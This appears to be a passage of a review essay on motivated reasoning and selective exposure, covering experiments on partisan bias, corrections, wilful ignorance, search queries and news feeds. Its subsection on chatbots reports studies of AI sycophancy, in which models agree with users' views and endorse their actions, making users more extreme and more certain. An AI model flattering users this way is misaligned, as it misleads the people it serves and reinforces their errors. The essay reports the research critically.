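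Ditto and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out rational explanations, but reply that their experiments used matched materials and asked about the quality of the evidence, not whether its conclusion was true. These precautions help rule out such explanations when participants can see how a study was done, because they then have less reason to infer its quality from its result, but help less when participants read only a short summary.

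### Separating the wish from the prior belief

Asking people to rate a study before they know its result can show how they judge its methods without their politics. In four preregistered experiments with 4,010 people, Celniker (2022), *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, had some participants rate the quality of a politically relevant study before learning what it found, and others afterwards. Those who knew the result rated the study differently from people with the same politics who did not, mainly by giving lower ratings to studies with unwelcome findings and much less by giving higher ratings to studies with welcome ones.

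This alone does not answer the objection, since an implausible result can be a reason to doubt a study. Celniker therefore also measured how participants felt about the issue and, separately, what they expected to be true. *Of preferences and priors*, a later article on the same experiments, reports that preferences and prior beliefs each affected the ratings independently. This is better evidence of a motive, but preferences and beliefs are closely related. If the questions measured beliefs imperfectly, some of the effect of belief would have shown up as an effect of preference.

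Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed the problem by designing a message that a person without a motive would find uninformative about its source. Participants answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change by giving their median, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. Thaler paid them for being close. They then heard that the true answer was either higher or lower than their number. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants estimated the probability that it was the truthful one.

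Suppose a participant's median is 40 and she hears "higher". Before hearing it, she gave the truthful source a probability P(T). The truthful source says "higher" when the answer is above 40, and the lying source says it when the answer is below 40. By her own account, both have probability ½. Bayes' rule gives

P(T | "higher") = ½ P(T) / [½ P(T) + ½ (1 − P(T))] = P(T).

The same holds for "lower", so neither message should change her trust in the source, however strongly she believes that the answer is near 40 and whatever her politics. The number 40 already reflects her prior belief, which is what explained the woman's doubts in the earlier example. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her party, something other than that belief is influencing her.

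Participants rated messages as about nine percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source when the messages favoured their party than when they went against it. Trust in messages on neutral subjects fell between the two, and a preregistered replication gave similar results. Participants also trusted messages more when these flattered their own performance.

The argument depends on participants stating their true medians. If a participant gave 40 but thought the answer had a 54.5% chance of being higher, she should believe "higher" 54.5% of the time and "lower" 45.5%, a gap of nine points even with no motive to prefer either. If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, her stated number needs to be off by only about a ninth of a standard deviation to produce this gap. People might make this error if they moved their answers towards a number that sounded moderate. Paying for accuracy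 discourages this, but a small bias in the first answer is still the most likely way for the test to go wrong.

Thaler's messages are also unlike news. People seldom learn only that the truth lies above their own guess, from a source that is either always right or always wrong. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, therefore designed a test for ordinary political information, based on the order in which people receive it. Someone who weighs all the evidence fairly should end up with the same belief whichever piece came first. If a wish distorts how people read evidence, the distortion should be greater when they form the wish before reading.

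In their first study, participants learned which party's figures backed real American ballot propositions, either before or after reading reasons for or against them. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties. An endorsement from participants' own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favourable reason did. Participants also found reasons more persuasive when these fitted the endorsement or their earlier opinion. Both patterns look like bias but can be explained without it. Seeing the endorsement before or after the reasons made no difference, and participants were no better at remembering reasons that suited their party.

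In the second study, Little and Nunnari did not mention parties and randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. Among participants who learned their side only after reading the information, those who had to argue for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. The beliefs of this second group moved towards their assigned side as they read, which suggests that they paid more attention to material they could use in their argument.

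Thaler found motivated judgements about politics, while Little and Nunnari found them only when people had a case to argue. The difference may come from the topics. Thaler chose issues on which Democrats and Republicans feel strongly, and few people care much about a ballot proposition that has supporters in both parties. Little and Nunnari's result also fits Kiil's replication, in which people spent longer on opposing arguments only when they were warned that they would have to explain the debate.

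Experiments have mostly found small effects when people simply stand to gain from one answer. In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026), a computer drew a ball from one of two urns, X or Y, and participants saw its colour and estimated the probability of X. The urns came in two versions, and a colour that pointed to X in one version could point to Y in the other, just as a fall in the number of flats could result from rent control or high interest rates. Participants sometimes earned a bonus if the urn was X, which raised their estimates for X by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

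Most of the effect came from the roughly 17% of participants who picked whichever version best fitted the colour and ignored the other. The bonus moved them by 8.4 points, compared with half a point for the more than 60% who took account of both versions. A slight preference can make people who reason this way switch from one explanation to its rival, which changes their conclusion.

Kunda's theory implies that people should have more freedom to believe what they like when the evidence is vague, but the results conflict. Qiao describes an experiment by Engelmann and colleagues in which wishful thinking was stronger when the evidence was more ambiguous, though it appeared only when participants faced a loss. Hu and Papadokonstantaki found the opposite with feedback about participants themselves. Participants favoured good news most when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and did not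 favour it when the accuracy was ambiguous.

### Whether corrections backfire

People who argue hard enough against an unwelcome fact might persuade themselves to believe the opposite more firmly. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this in 2010 and called it the backfire effect. Their participants read a news story in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some also read a correction saying that inspectors had found no such weapons. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed Iraq had possessed the weapons, compared with 34% of those who did not read it.

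Several theories predict this discounting. One is social judgement theory, which Zhou and Shen (2024) describe in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*. It holds that people accept one range of positions and reject another. A message in the range they reject fails to persuade them and can push them the other way, and that range widens the more the issue matters to them. Zhou and Shen also note that some parents still believe the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, years after the journal that published the claim retracted it.

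Larger experiments have mostly found no backfire. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and reported in 2019 that none had backfired, although they had chosen polarised issues where they thought a backfire was most likely. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and found that people who read evidence against their view either moved slightly towards the evidence or did not move.

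In 2022 Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggested that small studies sometimes still find that corrections backfire because people's answers vary by chance. They found that backfire appeared mostly on questions that people answered inconsistently from one occasion to the next. On such questions, some people will seem to believe a false claim more strongly after a correction, whatever its content.

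A correction that does not backfire may still achieve little. Nyhan argued in 2021 that misperceptions last mainly because the effects of corrections fade and people keep hearing the false claims from politicians and the media. People can also accept a correction without changing their loyalties. When Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood corrected statements that Donald Trump had made in the 2016 campaign, his supporters came to hold more accurate beliefs but liked him no less. So the parents who distrust the vaccine may not have reacted against the retraction. Some may never have heard of it, and others may have believed it for a while.

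How opponents present a challenge seems to matter more than the disagreement itself. *The Fairest Test* describes an experiment that built each counterargument from the participant's own beliefs about an issue they cared deeply about, which should have provoked the most resistance. Mild counterarguments left people less certain and weakened their attitudes, while vitriolic ones made their views more extreme. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, which includes experiments on President Obama's health care law, likewise finds that people take evidence against their side into account, but less so when the setting is hostile.

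## One-sidedness without a motive: haste, habit and one-sided questions

People can end up with one-sided information without wanting to protect anything. The woman who supports rent control may miss the study because she is in a hurry, because she still follows the news pages she picked years ago, or because she searched for "benefits of rent control" and got results about benefits. To estimate how much apparent avoidance is motivated, researchers need to compare people who would rather not know something with people who face the same choice but have no reason to mind knowing. The best-developed comparison of this kind comes from research on wilful ignorance.

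### The moral wiggle room game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2006), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether people who share money fairly in experiments care about the outcome or mainly dislike appearing unfair. One participant chose between two options that set her own pay and that of an anonymous partner. Option A paid her $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid them $5 each. When participants knew these amounts, 74% picked B, giving up $1 so that the partner would get $4 more.

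In a second version, the chooser still knew that A would pay her $6 and B $5, but not what the partner would get. Two sets of payments were possible, each equally likely.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for her, $1 for the partner | $6 for her, $5 for the partner |
| Option B | $5 for her, $5 for the partner | $5 for her, $1 for the partner |

She could click a button, free of charge, to find out which set applied, or she could choose straight away.

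If she doesn't click, the partner can expect ½ × $1 + ½ × $5 = $3 from either option, so choosing B costs her a dollar and does the partner no good on average. If she clicks and then picks whatever is better for the partner, she gives up a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average, and raises the partner's expected pay from $3 to $5. The partner gains four dollars for each dollar she gives up, the same trade most people accepted when they knew the payments, so anyone who would have picked B in the first version should click.

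But 44% did not look, according to a review by Grossman and Hua (2025), *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*. Among participants whose interests did conflict with the partner's, only 37% picked B, half the share who did so when the payments were known. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike looking unfair, to themselves or to others. Someone who has not looked can take the $6 and tell herself that it may have done no harm, which is the "wiggle room" in the title of Dana and colleagues' paper.

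People may simply have left the button alone because clicking took a little effort and delayed the payment, or because they felt less responsible for doing nothing than for acting. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed these differences by replacing the computer with two folders and requiring everyone to open one. One folder revealed the partner's payments and the other did not. The experimenters also arranged the payments so that they could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. Where interests conflicted, 22% chose the generous option, compared with 78% of people who knew the payments from the start. Only 27 people made choices in the whole experiment, so these percentages are very rough.

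Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 results from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information. If everyone who stayed ignorant took the option that paid them more, these figures imply that about two in five of them (15.6/40) would have chosen generously had they known, and the rest would have kept the money anyway.

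Vu and colleagues also found evidence consistent with people using ignorance as an excuse, to keep a good opinion of themselves. But the rate of ignorance varied widely between experiments. Grossman and Hua obtained the rate for 14 of the published studies, and it ranged from 16% to 73%. Such a large range suggests that something besides the wish for an excuse affects whether people look.

### Taking self-image out of the game

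Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested how much of this ignorance people choose for the sake of their self-image. They gave the chooser's payment to a stranger, so that the chooser was deciding what two other people would receive. They kept the options, amounts, button and odds the same.

In this version people can't act selfishly, so they don't need an excuse. A chooser who likes to think of herself as fair has good reason to click, because she can then pick the fair option at no cost to herself. If self-image explained all the avoidance in the original game, nearly everyone should now look. Exley and Kessler ran the comparison in six studies. The table shows how many people chose without looking and what share of the original avoidance remained when self-image could no longer explain it. The shares may differ slightly from those calculated from the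 rounded percentages.

| Study | People compared | Most the chooser could earn | Did not look, own money at stake | Did not look, only strangers' money at stake | Share of avoidance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 397 | $0.60 | 67% | 55% | 81% |
| 2 | 399 | $0.60 | 72% | 55% | 76% |
| 3 | 386 | $0.60 | 65% | 52% | 78% |
| 4 | 222 | $6 | 62% | 41% | 66% |
| 5 | 395 | $0.60 | 65% | 56% | 86% |
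| 6 | 401 | $6 | 72% | 51% | 71% |

Exley and Kessler's first working paper (2021) reported the first four studies, with 4,626 participants, and estimated that self-image did not explain 66% to 81% of the avoidance. In the final article, which has 6,421 participants counting all the additional conditions, the range is 66% to 86%. Self-image did matter, since people looked less often in every study when their own money was at stake, but it accounted for 14% to 34% of the avoidance. The 34% figure came from the only in-person study, run with students in a laboratory. Exley and Kessler warn against reading much into the exact percentages, and they suspect that image matters more where other people can see what someone does.

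Earlier researchers had estimated the role of self-image differently. In the first study, 67% of people did not look, but only 33% took the selfish option when they knew that it would hurt their partner. The usual reasoning was that this selfish third had no use for the information, and that the other 34% who did not look cared about their partner and therefore wanted an excuse. That would make self-image responsible for half of the avoidance, compared with 19% in the new comparison. The older method can overestimate the role of self-image, since people who care about their partner may also fail to click because they are distracted or have misunderstood the game. It can also underestimate it, since selfish people may enjoy having an excuse.

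People might pay less attention when only strangers' money is at stake, so Exley and Kessler ran a third version in which the chooser received both payments. Without looking, her best choice was A, which paid $0.70 or $1.10 with equal probability, an average of $0.90. If she looked, she could take $1.00 from B in the first case and $1.10 from A in the second, an average of $1.05. Looking took one click and one more screen and earned her 15 cents more on average, yet 55% did not look, almost the same as the 56% who did not look when the money went to strangers. Earning less for themselves could not protect their self-image, so these people must have had some other reason.

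Exley and Kessler also tested other possible reasons for not looking. Some people may dislike having to favour one person over another, or may dread learning that the payments they hoped for are impossible. When they changed the amounts so that neither could happen, the share who did not look on behalf of strangers fell from 54% to 44%.

The layout of the screen had a much larger effect. In the usual version, participants can choose A, choose B or reveal the payments, all on one screen, so someone who clicks at random will count as avoiding information two times out of three. When Exley and Kessler first asked participants whether they wanted to see the payments, and only then let them choose, avoidance in the original game fell from 65% to 21%. Self-image could still explain this drop, because declining outright is a poorer excuse than never getting round to looking. But avoidance also fell,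 from 45% to 20%, when participants chose for strangers, with the amounts that removed any conflict. Exley and Kessler attribute the avoidance that disappeared to inattention, laziness and confusion. Few participants were simply indifferent to others, since 97% chose the option that was better for both people when there was one and they could see the payments.

Grossman and Hua list findings that are harder to explain by inattention. Some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money, and in some experiments participants readily looked once ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the 41% to 56% of Exley and Kessler's participants who had no use for an excuse and still did not look. Exley and Kessler suggest that even people who pay to avoid information may be paying to avoid thinking. It is also possible that some people have a motive for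 staying ignorant while others are inattentive.

Many of these participants would not meet Golman and colleagues' conditions for active avoidance, because they had no wish to remain ignorant. The percentages do not apply to politics, where people have opinions as well as money at stake. But most experiments on political reading, including the one in which Frimer and colleagues let people give up money, have no comparison group like Exley and Kessler's.

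### Looking for cases that fit

Even attentive people may collect one-sided evidence because of the questions they ask. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. Many students guessed that the rule was even numbers going up by two. They tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, heard "yes" each time and confidently announced their guess. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 students got it right the first time they announced a rule. The others could have discovered their mistake by trying a set they expected to fail, such as 1, 2, 3.

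In 1987 Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha named this habit the positive test strategy. They argued that in many situations it is the best way to find out that one is wrong, and that it doesn't come from a wish to be proved right.

Suppose that a student with no opinion about rent control wants to know where the number of rented flats is shrinking. She guesses that it is shrinking in cities with rent control and nowhere else. Of 100 cities, 10 have rent control and 10 have a shrinking number of flats, and 8 are in both groups. If she checks a city with rent control, the chance that it contradicts her guess is 2/10, or 20%. If she checks a city without it, the chance is 2/90, or about 2%. Checking where she expects her guess to hold is nine times as likely to expose the mistake, because there are two exceptions among the 10 cities with rent control and only two among the 90 without it.

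Now suppose that high interest rates have reduced the number of flats in 50 cities, including all 10 with rent control. Every city with rent control that she checks will fit her guess. She would have to check the other 90, of which 40 would contradict her guess, to discover that rent control isn't needed to explain the decline. Wason's students were in this position because the true rule was wider than their guess.

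The student has no stake in the answer, so she has no reason to avoid the other 90 cities. If she opposed rent control, she would probably start with the same guess and her behaviour would look the same, but the habit would also leave her belief unchallenged.

### Search terms that lean one way

Wason answered each guess with a yes or no, but a search engine returns pages that match what the user typed, so a one-sided query can bring back one-sided evidence. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of how much this matters, with 9,906 participants.

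In the first study, 768 people stated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a search term for each. A research assistant who did not know the purpose of the study then judged whether each term leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does and "caffeine health effects" does not. In separate studies, Leung and Urminsky randomly gave people one of two opposite terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", had them search for it on Google, and then asked for their beliefs. The table shows both sets of results.

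| Topic | Search terms that leaned one way | Correlation between the term's direction and the person's belief | Gap in beliefs after opposite searches (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Future petrol prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Effects of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
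| Effects of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |

Most people's search terms were neutral, and their beliefs were only weakly related to what they typed. But one-sided searches could lead to quite different beliefs, with a gap of more than one standard deviation on nuclear energy. To check that people were responding to the pages and not to the wording of the query, Leung and Urminsky showed another 251 people the same balanced results on caffeine but told them the results came from one of three queries. Beliefs did not differ between the three groups.

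Some of the participants may have wanted to confirm what they thought. Leung and Urminsky therefore asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, write a search term for it and say why they had chosen that term. The terms again leaned towards what people already believed (a correlation of 0.34), but only 8% said they had wanted to confirm it. Without them, the correlation was still 0.31. In three other studies that asked, the share was between 5% and 11%. These answers are limited evidence, because on Kunda's account people do not notice when a wish influences their reasoning. The choice of topic is stronger evidence against a motive, since few people have a strong wish about the health effects of a food they picked because they were unsure about it.

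In one test, 751 people each wrote their own query about caffeine, but half then had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks" instead. Among those who used their own query, people who had started one point higher on the scale ended up 0.64 points higher on average, compared with 0.55 among those who used the balanced query. The balanced query therefore weakened the influence of people's earlier beliefs only slightly. Search results can also affect behaviour. Leung and Urminsky had 346 students in the Netherlands search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then let them choose an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% took the one with caffeine, compared with 36% of those who read about risks.

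Searching a second time did not seem to correct the problem. When Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to search again, their final beliefs were tied to their initial ones at least as closely as those of people who had searched once, though this study had only 130 participants. In another study, with 431, the researchers asked some people before they searched to consider how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite term. This nearly halved the gap between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. Leung and Urminsky stress that the gap did not disappear, but the reduction is still useful. The reminder also told people exactly which alternative to think about, and someone searching at home would have to come up with it herself.

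Changing the search results had clearer effects. On a search engine that Leung and Urminsky built, 770 people typed their own queries about how age affects thinking ability. Half saw Google's results for their query, and half unknowingly saw a mixture of results from both sides of the question. Those who saw the mixture ended up with a view of older people's abilities that was 0.6 points more favourable. In a smaller study on caffeine, alternating results from the person's own query with results from a balanced one also moved beliefs, by half a point. People found the broader results as useful and relevant as the ones they had asked for.

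Chatbots produced the same pattern. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people a ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) answer to one of two opposite queries. The answers mentioned the other side, but the two groups' beliefs still differed by about half a standard deviation on petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot about age and mental ability. The chatbot had instructions either to give the most relevant answer or to cover several perspectives, with a limit of about 250 words in both cases. The broader answers moved beliefs by a little under 0.6 points, and people rated them as equally useful. An early version of Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing also broadened some queries, such as rewriting "nuclear energy is good" as "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did so inconsistently and did not remove the effect of one-sided searches about caffeine.

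These studies measured whether beliefs changed, and a changed belief can be less accurate than the old one. Leung and Urminsky note that on a subject full of false claims, a broader set of results may expose some users to more of them. They also expect broader results to have less effect on people with strong views, who can discount what they see in the ways the previous section described.

### Staying with the news pages one has

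Much of what people read reaches them without a search, because of choices they made long ago and have not thought about since. For *Frictions in News Consumption*, Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026) surveyed 3,353 American Facebook users about the news pages they followed, which supply a large part of the news in a user's feed. Only 28% said they usually found the pages they followed by searching. The other 72% usually followed a page because someone had shared a story from it or Facebook had recommended it. When asked to name the last page they had followed, 70% said they could not remember, and of those who thought they could, 8% were right.

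The users also said what mix of pages they would like to have, and on average it was less partisan and more reliable than their own. The difference in partisanship was about the same as that between MSNBC, a left-leaning television channel, and the *New York Times*. Most users knew roughly how far their pages leaned left or right, so ignorance of the slant does not explain why they had kept them.

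If people follow one-sided pages because they want to avoid the other side, an easy chance to change which pages they follow should make little difference. In a five-week experiment, Braghieri and colleagues showed each user in one group 12 popular news outlets from across the political spectrum that she did not follow, along with pages she already followed. She could add or drop any of them with one click. The researchers neither paid users to make changes nor encouraged them to. A second group received reliability ratings for various outlets, but no list to click on.

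Among those who saw the list, 71% changed at least one page, and the average number of pages added was 1.90, compared with 0.09 among those who received only the ratings. Among the people offered a list, the average slant of their pages fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, mainly because they added outlets from the opposing side. Both Democrats and Republicans added such outlets, and the share of these outlets more than tripled. Most of the changes were still in place four weeks later. Among participants who let the researchers record their browsing, following a page through the list more than doubled the chance that they visited its website in the next month.

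People who saw the ratings together with the list ended up following more reliable pages than the control group, while people who saw the list alone did not. The ratings therefore changed what people followed only when people saw them while choosing pages.

The effort of changing pages is unlikely to explain these results. Following one takes about three seconds, which Braghieri and colleagues value at no more than 2.5 cents of a participant's time. Inertia explains them better, since people had never deliberately chosen their mix of outlets. The researchers' politically balanced list may still have influenced them, because almost nobody added outlets that were not on it. But users did not click at random. Simulated random choices from the same list produced different results, and the actual choices brought people closer to the mix they had said they wanted a week earlier.

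Participants might also have picked opposing pages to please the researchers. To test this, Braghieri and colleagues had one group withdraw the researchers' permission to see their pages before choosing, and asked for it back only at the end of the study. This group's choices were similar to the other participants'. The researchers recruited the sample through Facebook advertisements, and it was older, more educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole, but weighting it to match the population barely changed the results.

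The findings fit the de facto selectivity that Freedman and Sears described in the 1960s, though friends' posts and Facebook's recommendations now do some of what neighbours and the local paper did then. Inattention can also keep people from hearing corrections. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used survey and browsing data from around the 2020 and 2022 American elections to study why media challenges to the myth of widespread election fraud often failed to reach the public. They found that few people had heavily skewed online news diets, so refusing to read the other side's news cannot be the main reason.

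### Chatbots that agree with their users

*Framing the Narrative* found that chatbots can also shift their answers towards the politics a user has stated. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It can arise because companies train models to give answers that people rate highly, and people often rate agreement highly.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that relies on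 user ratings has little reason to make its chatbot less agreeable.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found similar effects on political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, participants held more extreme views and were more certain of them, while a chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the one that disagreed very biased. Rathje and colleagues attributed the change in opinion to the agreeable chatbot's one-sided facts, and the enjoyment to its praise and validation. One-sided facts can therefore persuade a user who isn't seeking agreement, though she may come back because she likes being agreed with.

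Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) showed this most directly in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, by adapting Wason's number game. Their 557 participants tried to work out a rule with a chatbot's help. If a chatbot gives a user only examples that fit her guess, as Wason's students did for themselves, each one seems to support it, so she grows more confident without getting closer to the rule, even if she reasons perfectly. Ordinary chatbots hindered participants about as much as chatbots instructed to be agreeable. Participants who saw examples drawn from the true rule regardless of their guesses discovered it about five times as often.

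## Protecting one's time or protecting one's belief

Many of the people in the previous section would probably have read both sides if somebody had made it easy. Others know what they are skipping and can give a reason. The woman who supports rent control could read about housing every evening and never finish, so she has to leave most of it unread, including most of what would challenge her. But if she were afraid of the article, she would also say she didn't have time, and she might believe it.

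### The cost of attention

The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957) that most voters have good reason to know little about politics. He pointed out that even free information takes time to absorb, so a sensible person gathers more only while the expected improvement in her decision is worth more than the time. For a voter the expected improvement is tiny, because one vote almost never decides an election. Suppose the better housing policy would be worth $5,000 to a voter, an article would switch her vote from the wrong side to the right one, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Reading the article is then worth half a cent to her. Downs called such ignorance rational. He thought everyone would be better off if the whole electorate were well informed, but no single voter can bring that about by studying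 harder.

This does not conflict with Good's theorem, which covers only information that takes no time, effort or money to acquire. It also does not explain one-sided reading, because an article in favour of rent control is worth half a cent too, and a voter who followed Downs's reasoning would read neither side. Downs did allow for people who inform themselves anyway, because they enjoy it or want to influence other voters. Either reason could lead the woman to read only her own side, whether for pleasure or to collect arguments.

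Economists use the term rational inattention for the idea that people should direct their limited attention to where it is most useful. Golman and colleagues add that people can also choose what to attend to based on how they expect it to make them feel, following pleasant news closely and neglecting unpleasant news that would be more useful. An investor who checks her account once a year because she has no plans to sell is saving attention. If she checked it every day when the market was rising and never when it was falling, lack of time would not explain the pattern.

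Some psychologists recommend learning to ignore information. Hertwig, Kozyreva and colleagues (2023), in *‘Critical Ignoring’ May Be Just as Vital as Critical Thinking*, argue that nobody has time to carefully evaluate everything they come across online, and that people who try end up giving their attention to those who set out to capture it. *Citizens Versus the Internet* gives an extreme example. By one estimate, the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments a year, mostly to distract people from awkward subjects rather than to argue with critics. Someone who weighed each comment on its merits would be distracted, as the government intended.

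Hertwig and colleagues suggest turning off notifications, refusing to argue with trolls, and checking an unfamiliar website by finding out what others say about the organisation behind it. Professional fact-checkers use this last method, called lateral reading, and open new tabs to do it before they read the site. Students, and even university professors, tend to read the site itself closely, and a professional design can easily mislead them.

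Lateral reading saves time because a person can reject a source without following its arguments, but it is only as reliable as the people she consults. If the woman asks her tenants' group about an economist who criticises rent control, they may tell her that landlords pay him, and she will close the tab believing she has checked the source.

### Choosing between two slanted sources

Someone who wants only the truth may still do best to consult a source biased toward what she already believes. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem* (Latin for "hear the other side"), worked out when this is true. To put their model in terms of rent control, suppose the woman has time for one newspaper. The tenants' newspaper reports the truth when its journalists know it, and otherwise prints that rent control does no harm. The landlords' newspaper does the same, except that its default is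 to print that rent control reduces the number of flats. Each newspaper can therefore be wrong in only one direction.

Let π be the probability that the woman gives to her own view, that rent control does no harm. Let λ₁ be the chance that the tenants' paper denies the harm when there is some, and λ₂ the chance that the landlords' paper reports harm when there is none. If she believes whatever she reads, the tenants' paper will mislead her with probability (1 − π)λ₁ and the landlords' paper with probability πλ₂. The landlords' paper is the better choice only if

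λ₂ < ((1 − π)/π) λ₁.

If she is 60% sure that rent control is harmless, the landlords' paper must err less than two-thirds as often as the tenants' paper. If she is 80% sure, it must err less than a quarter as often. The requirement becomes stricter because the landlords' paper makes its mistakes when rent control is harmless, which she thinks is probably the case. The tenants' paper can also surprise her by reporting that rent control has reduced the number of flats. She can be certain that such a report is true, because the editors would never print it without knowing.

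Montanari and Nunnari tested the model in 2017 with 201 Americans, who guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn of ten blue and red balls. Participants knew how many of each colour the urn held, and before guessing they had to choose one of two experts to consult. When they didn't know the colour, one expert said "blue" and the other said "red". Participants knew how often each expert was uninformed. Each participant played five rounds and earned a dollar if the guess in a randomly chosen round was right. The table gives the chance of a correct guess for someone who uses the expert's answer as well as possible, and the share of choices that went to the expert who leaned towards the likelier colour.

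| Probability of the likelier colour | Error rate, supporting expert | Error rate, contrary expert | Correct with supporting expert | Correct with contrary expert | Chose supporting expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 24% |

In the last row, someone who always believed the contrary expert would be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.3). If she ignored him and guessed the more likely colour, she would be right 80% of the time, so she gains nothing by consulting him.

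When the experts were equally reliable, participants chose the supporting one about two-thirds of the time, as the model recommends. That is close to the 66% preference for agreeing articles implied by Hart and colleagues' average. The two kinds of experiment are too different to compare directly, but participants in this one had no belief about the coloured ball to defend, so a preference of that size need not come from a defence motive.

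When the contrary expert was more reliable, participants chose him three-quarters of the time, whether or not he was the better choice. Montanari and Nunnari conclude that participants simply listened to whoever was more reliable and gave too little weight to how likely each colour was beforehand. In the last condition, they guessed worse than they would have by ignoring both experts. They also often failed to believe an expert who spoke against his own lean, although such a report was certain to be true. An addendum to the published article, *Audi alteram partem* (2026), only supplied missing supplementary files.

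In this model, a reader would guess no better if she had time for both papers. If the papers agree, she knows the answer. If each prints its usual line, she should side with the paper she would have chosen if she could read only one. Her guess is therefore the same as if she had read only that paper, though she is certain of it more often.

But people seldom know how often a newspaper is wrong, and their estimate may depend on the belief in question. If the woman thinks the landlords' paper is usually wrong because it keeps reporting that rent control does harm, then by the formula she should avoid the paper, and she will have used her belief about rent control to justify not testing that belief.

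### Arguments for not listening

Philosophers have asked whether someone who is right needs to listen to opposing arguments. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce recalled that a friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. The friend reasoned that Peirce accepted that free trade was the true doctrine, did not want to believe anything false, and was not expert enough to spot a fallacy.

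Saul Kripke turned this reasoning into a paradox. If the woman knows that rent control does no harm, then any evidence of harm is misleading. She does not want to be misled, so she should ignore it. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, presents a version of the paradox and Gilbert Harman's solution in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*. Before she sees contrary evidence, the woman may be justified in believing that it would mislead her. But once she has seen some, she may no longer be justified in her original belief, and then she has no grounds for calling the evidence misleading.

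Kelly adds that the dogmatist's conclusions depend on the order in which she happens to meet the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree and she tosses a coin to decide whom to visit first, she will believe the first and dismiss the second as misleading. She would have reached the opposite view if the coin had landed the other way. Kelly, like Little and Nunnari, assumes that the order of the evidence should make no difference. He accepts some exceptions to his case against dogmatism. For example, he thinks Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject Zeno's arguments that motion is impossible, even if none of them could find the mistake.

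Kelly is more sympathetic to people who examine contrary evidence more closely than evidence for their own side. He compares two ways in which Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, might reject Socrates' argument that the soul is immortal. Cebes might reason that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. Or his disbelief might make him search so thoroughly that he finds a real ambiguity he would otherwise have missed. In the second case he rejects the argument because of the ambiguity, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortality had found it.

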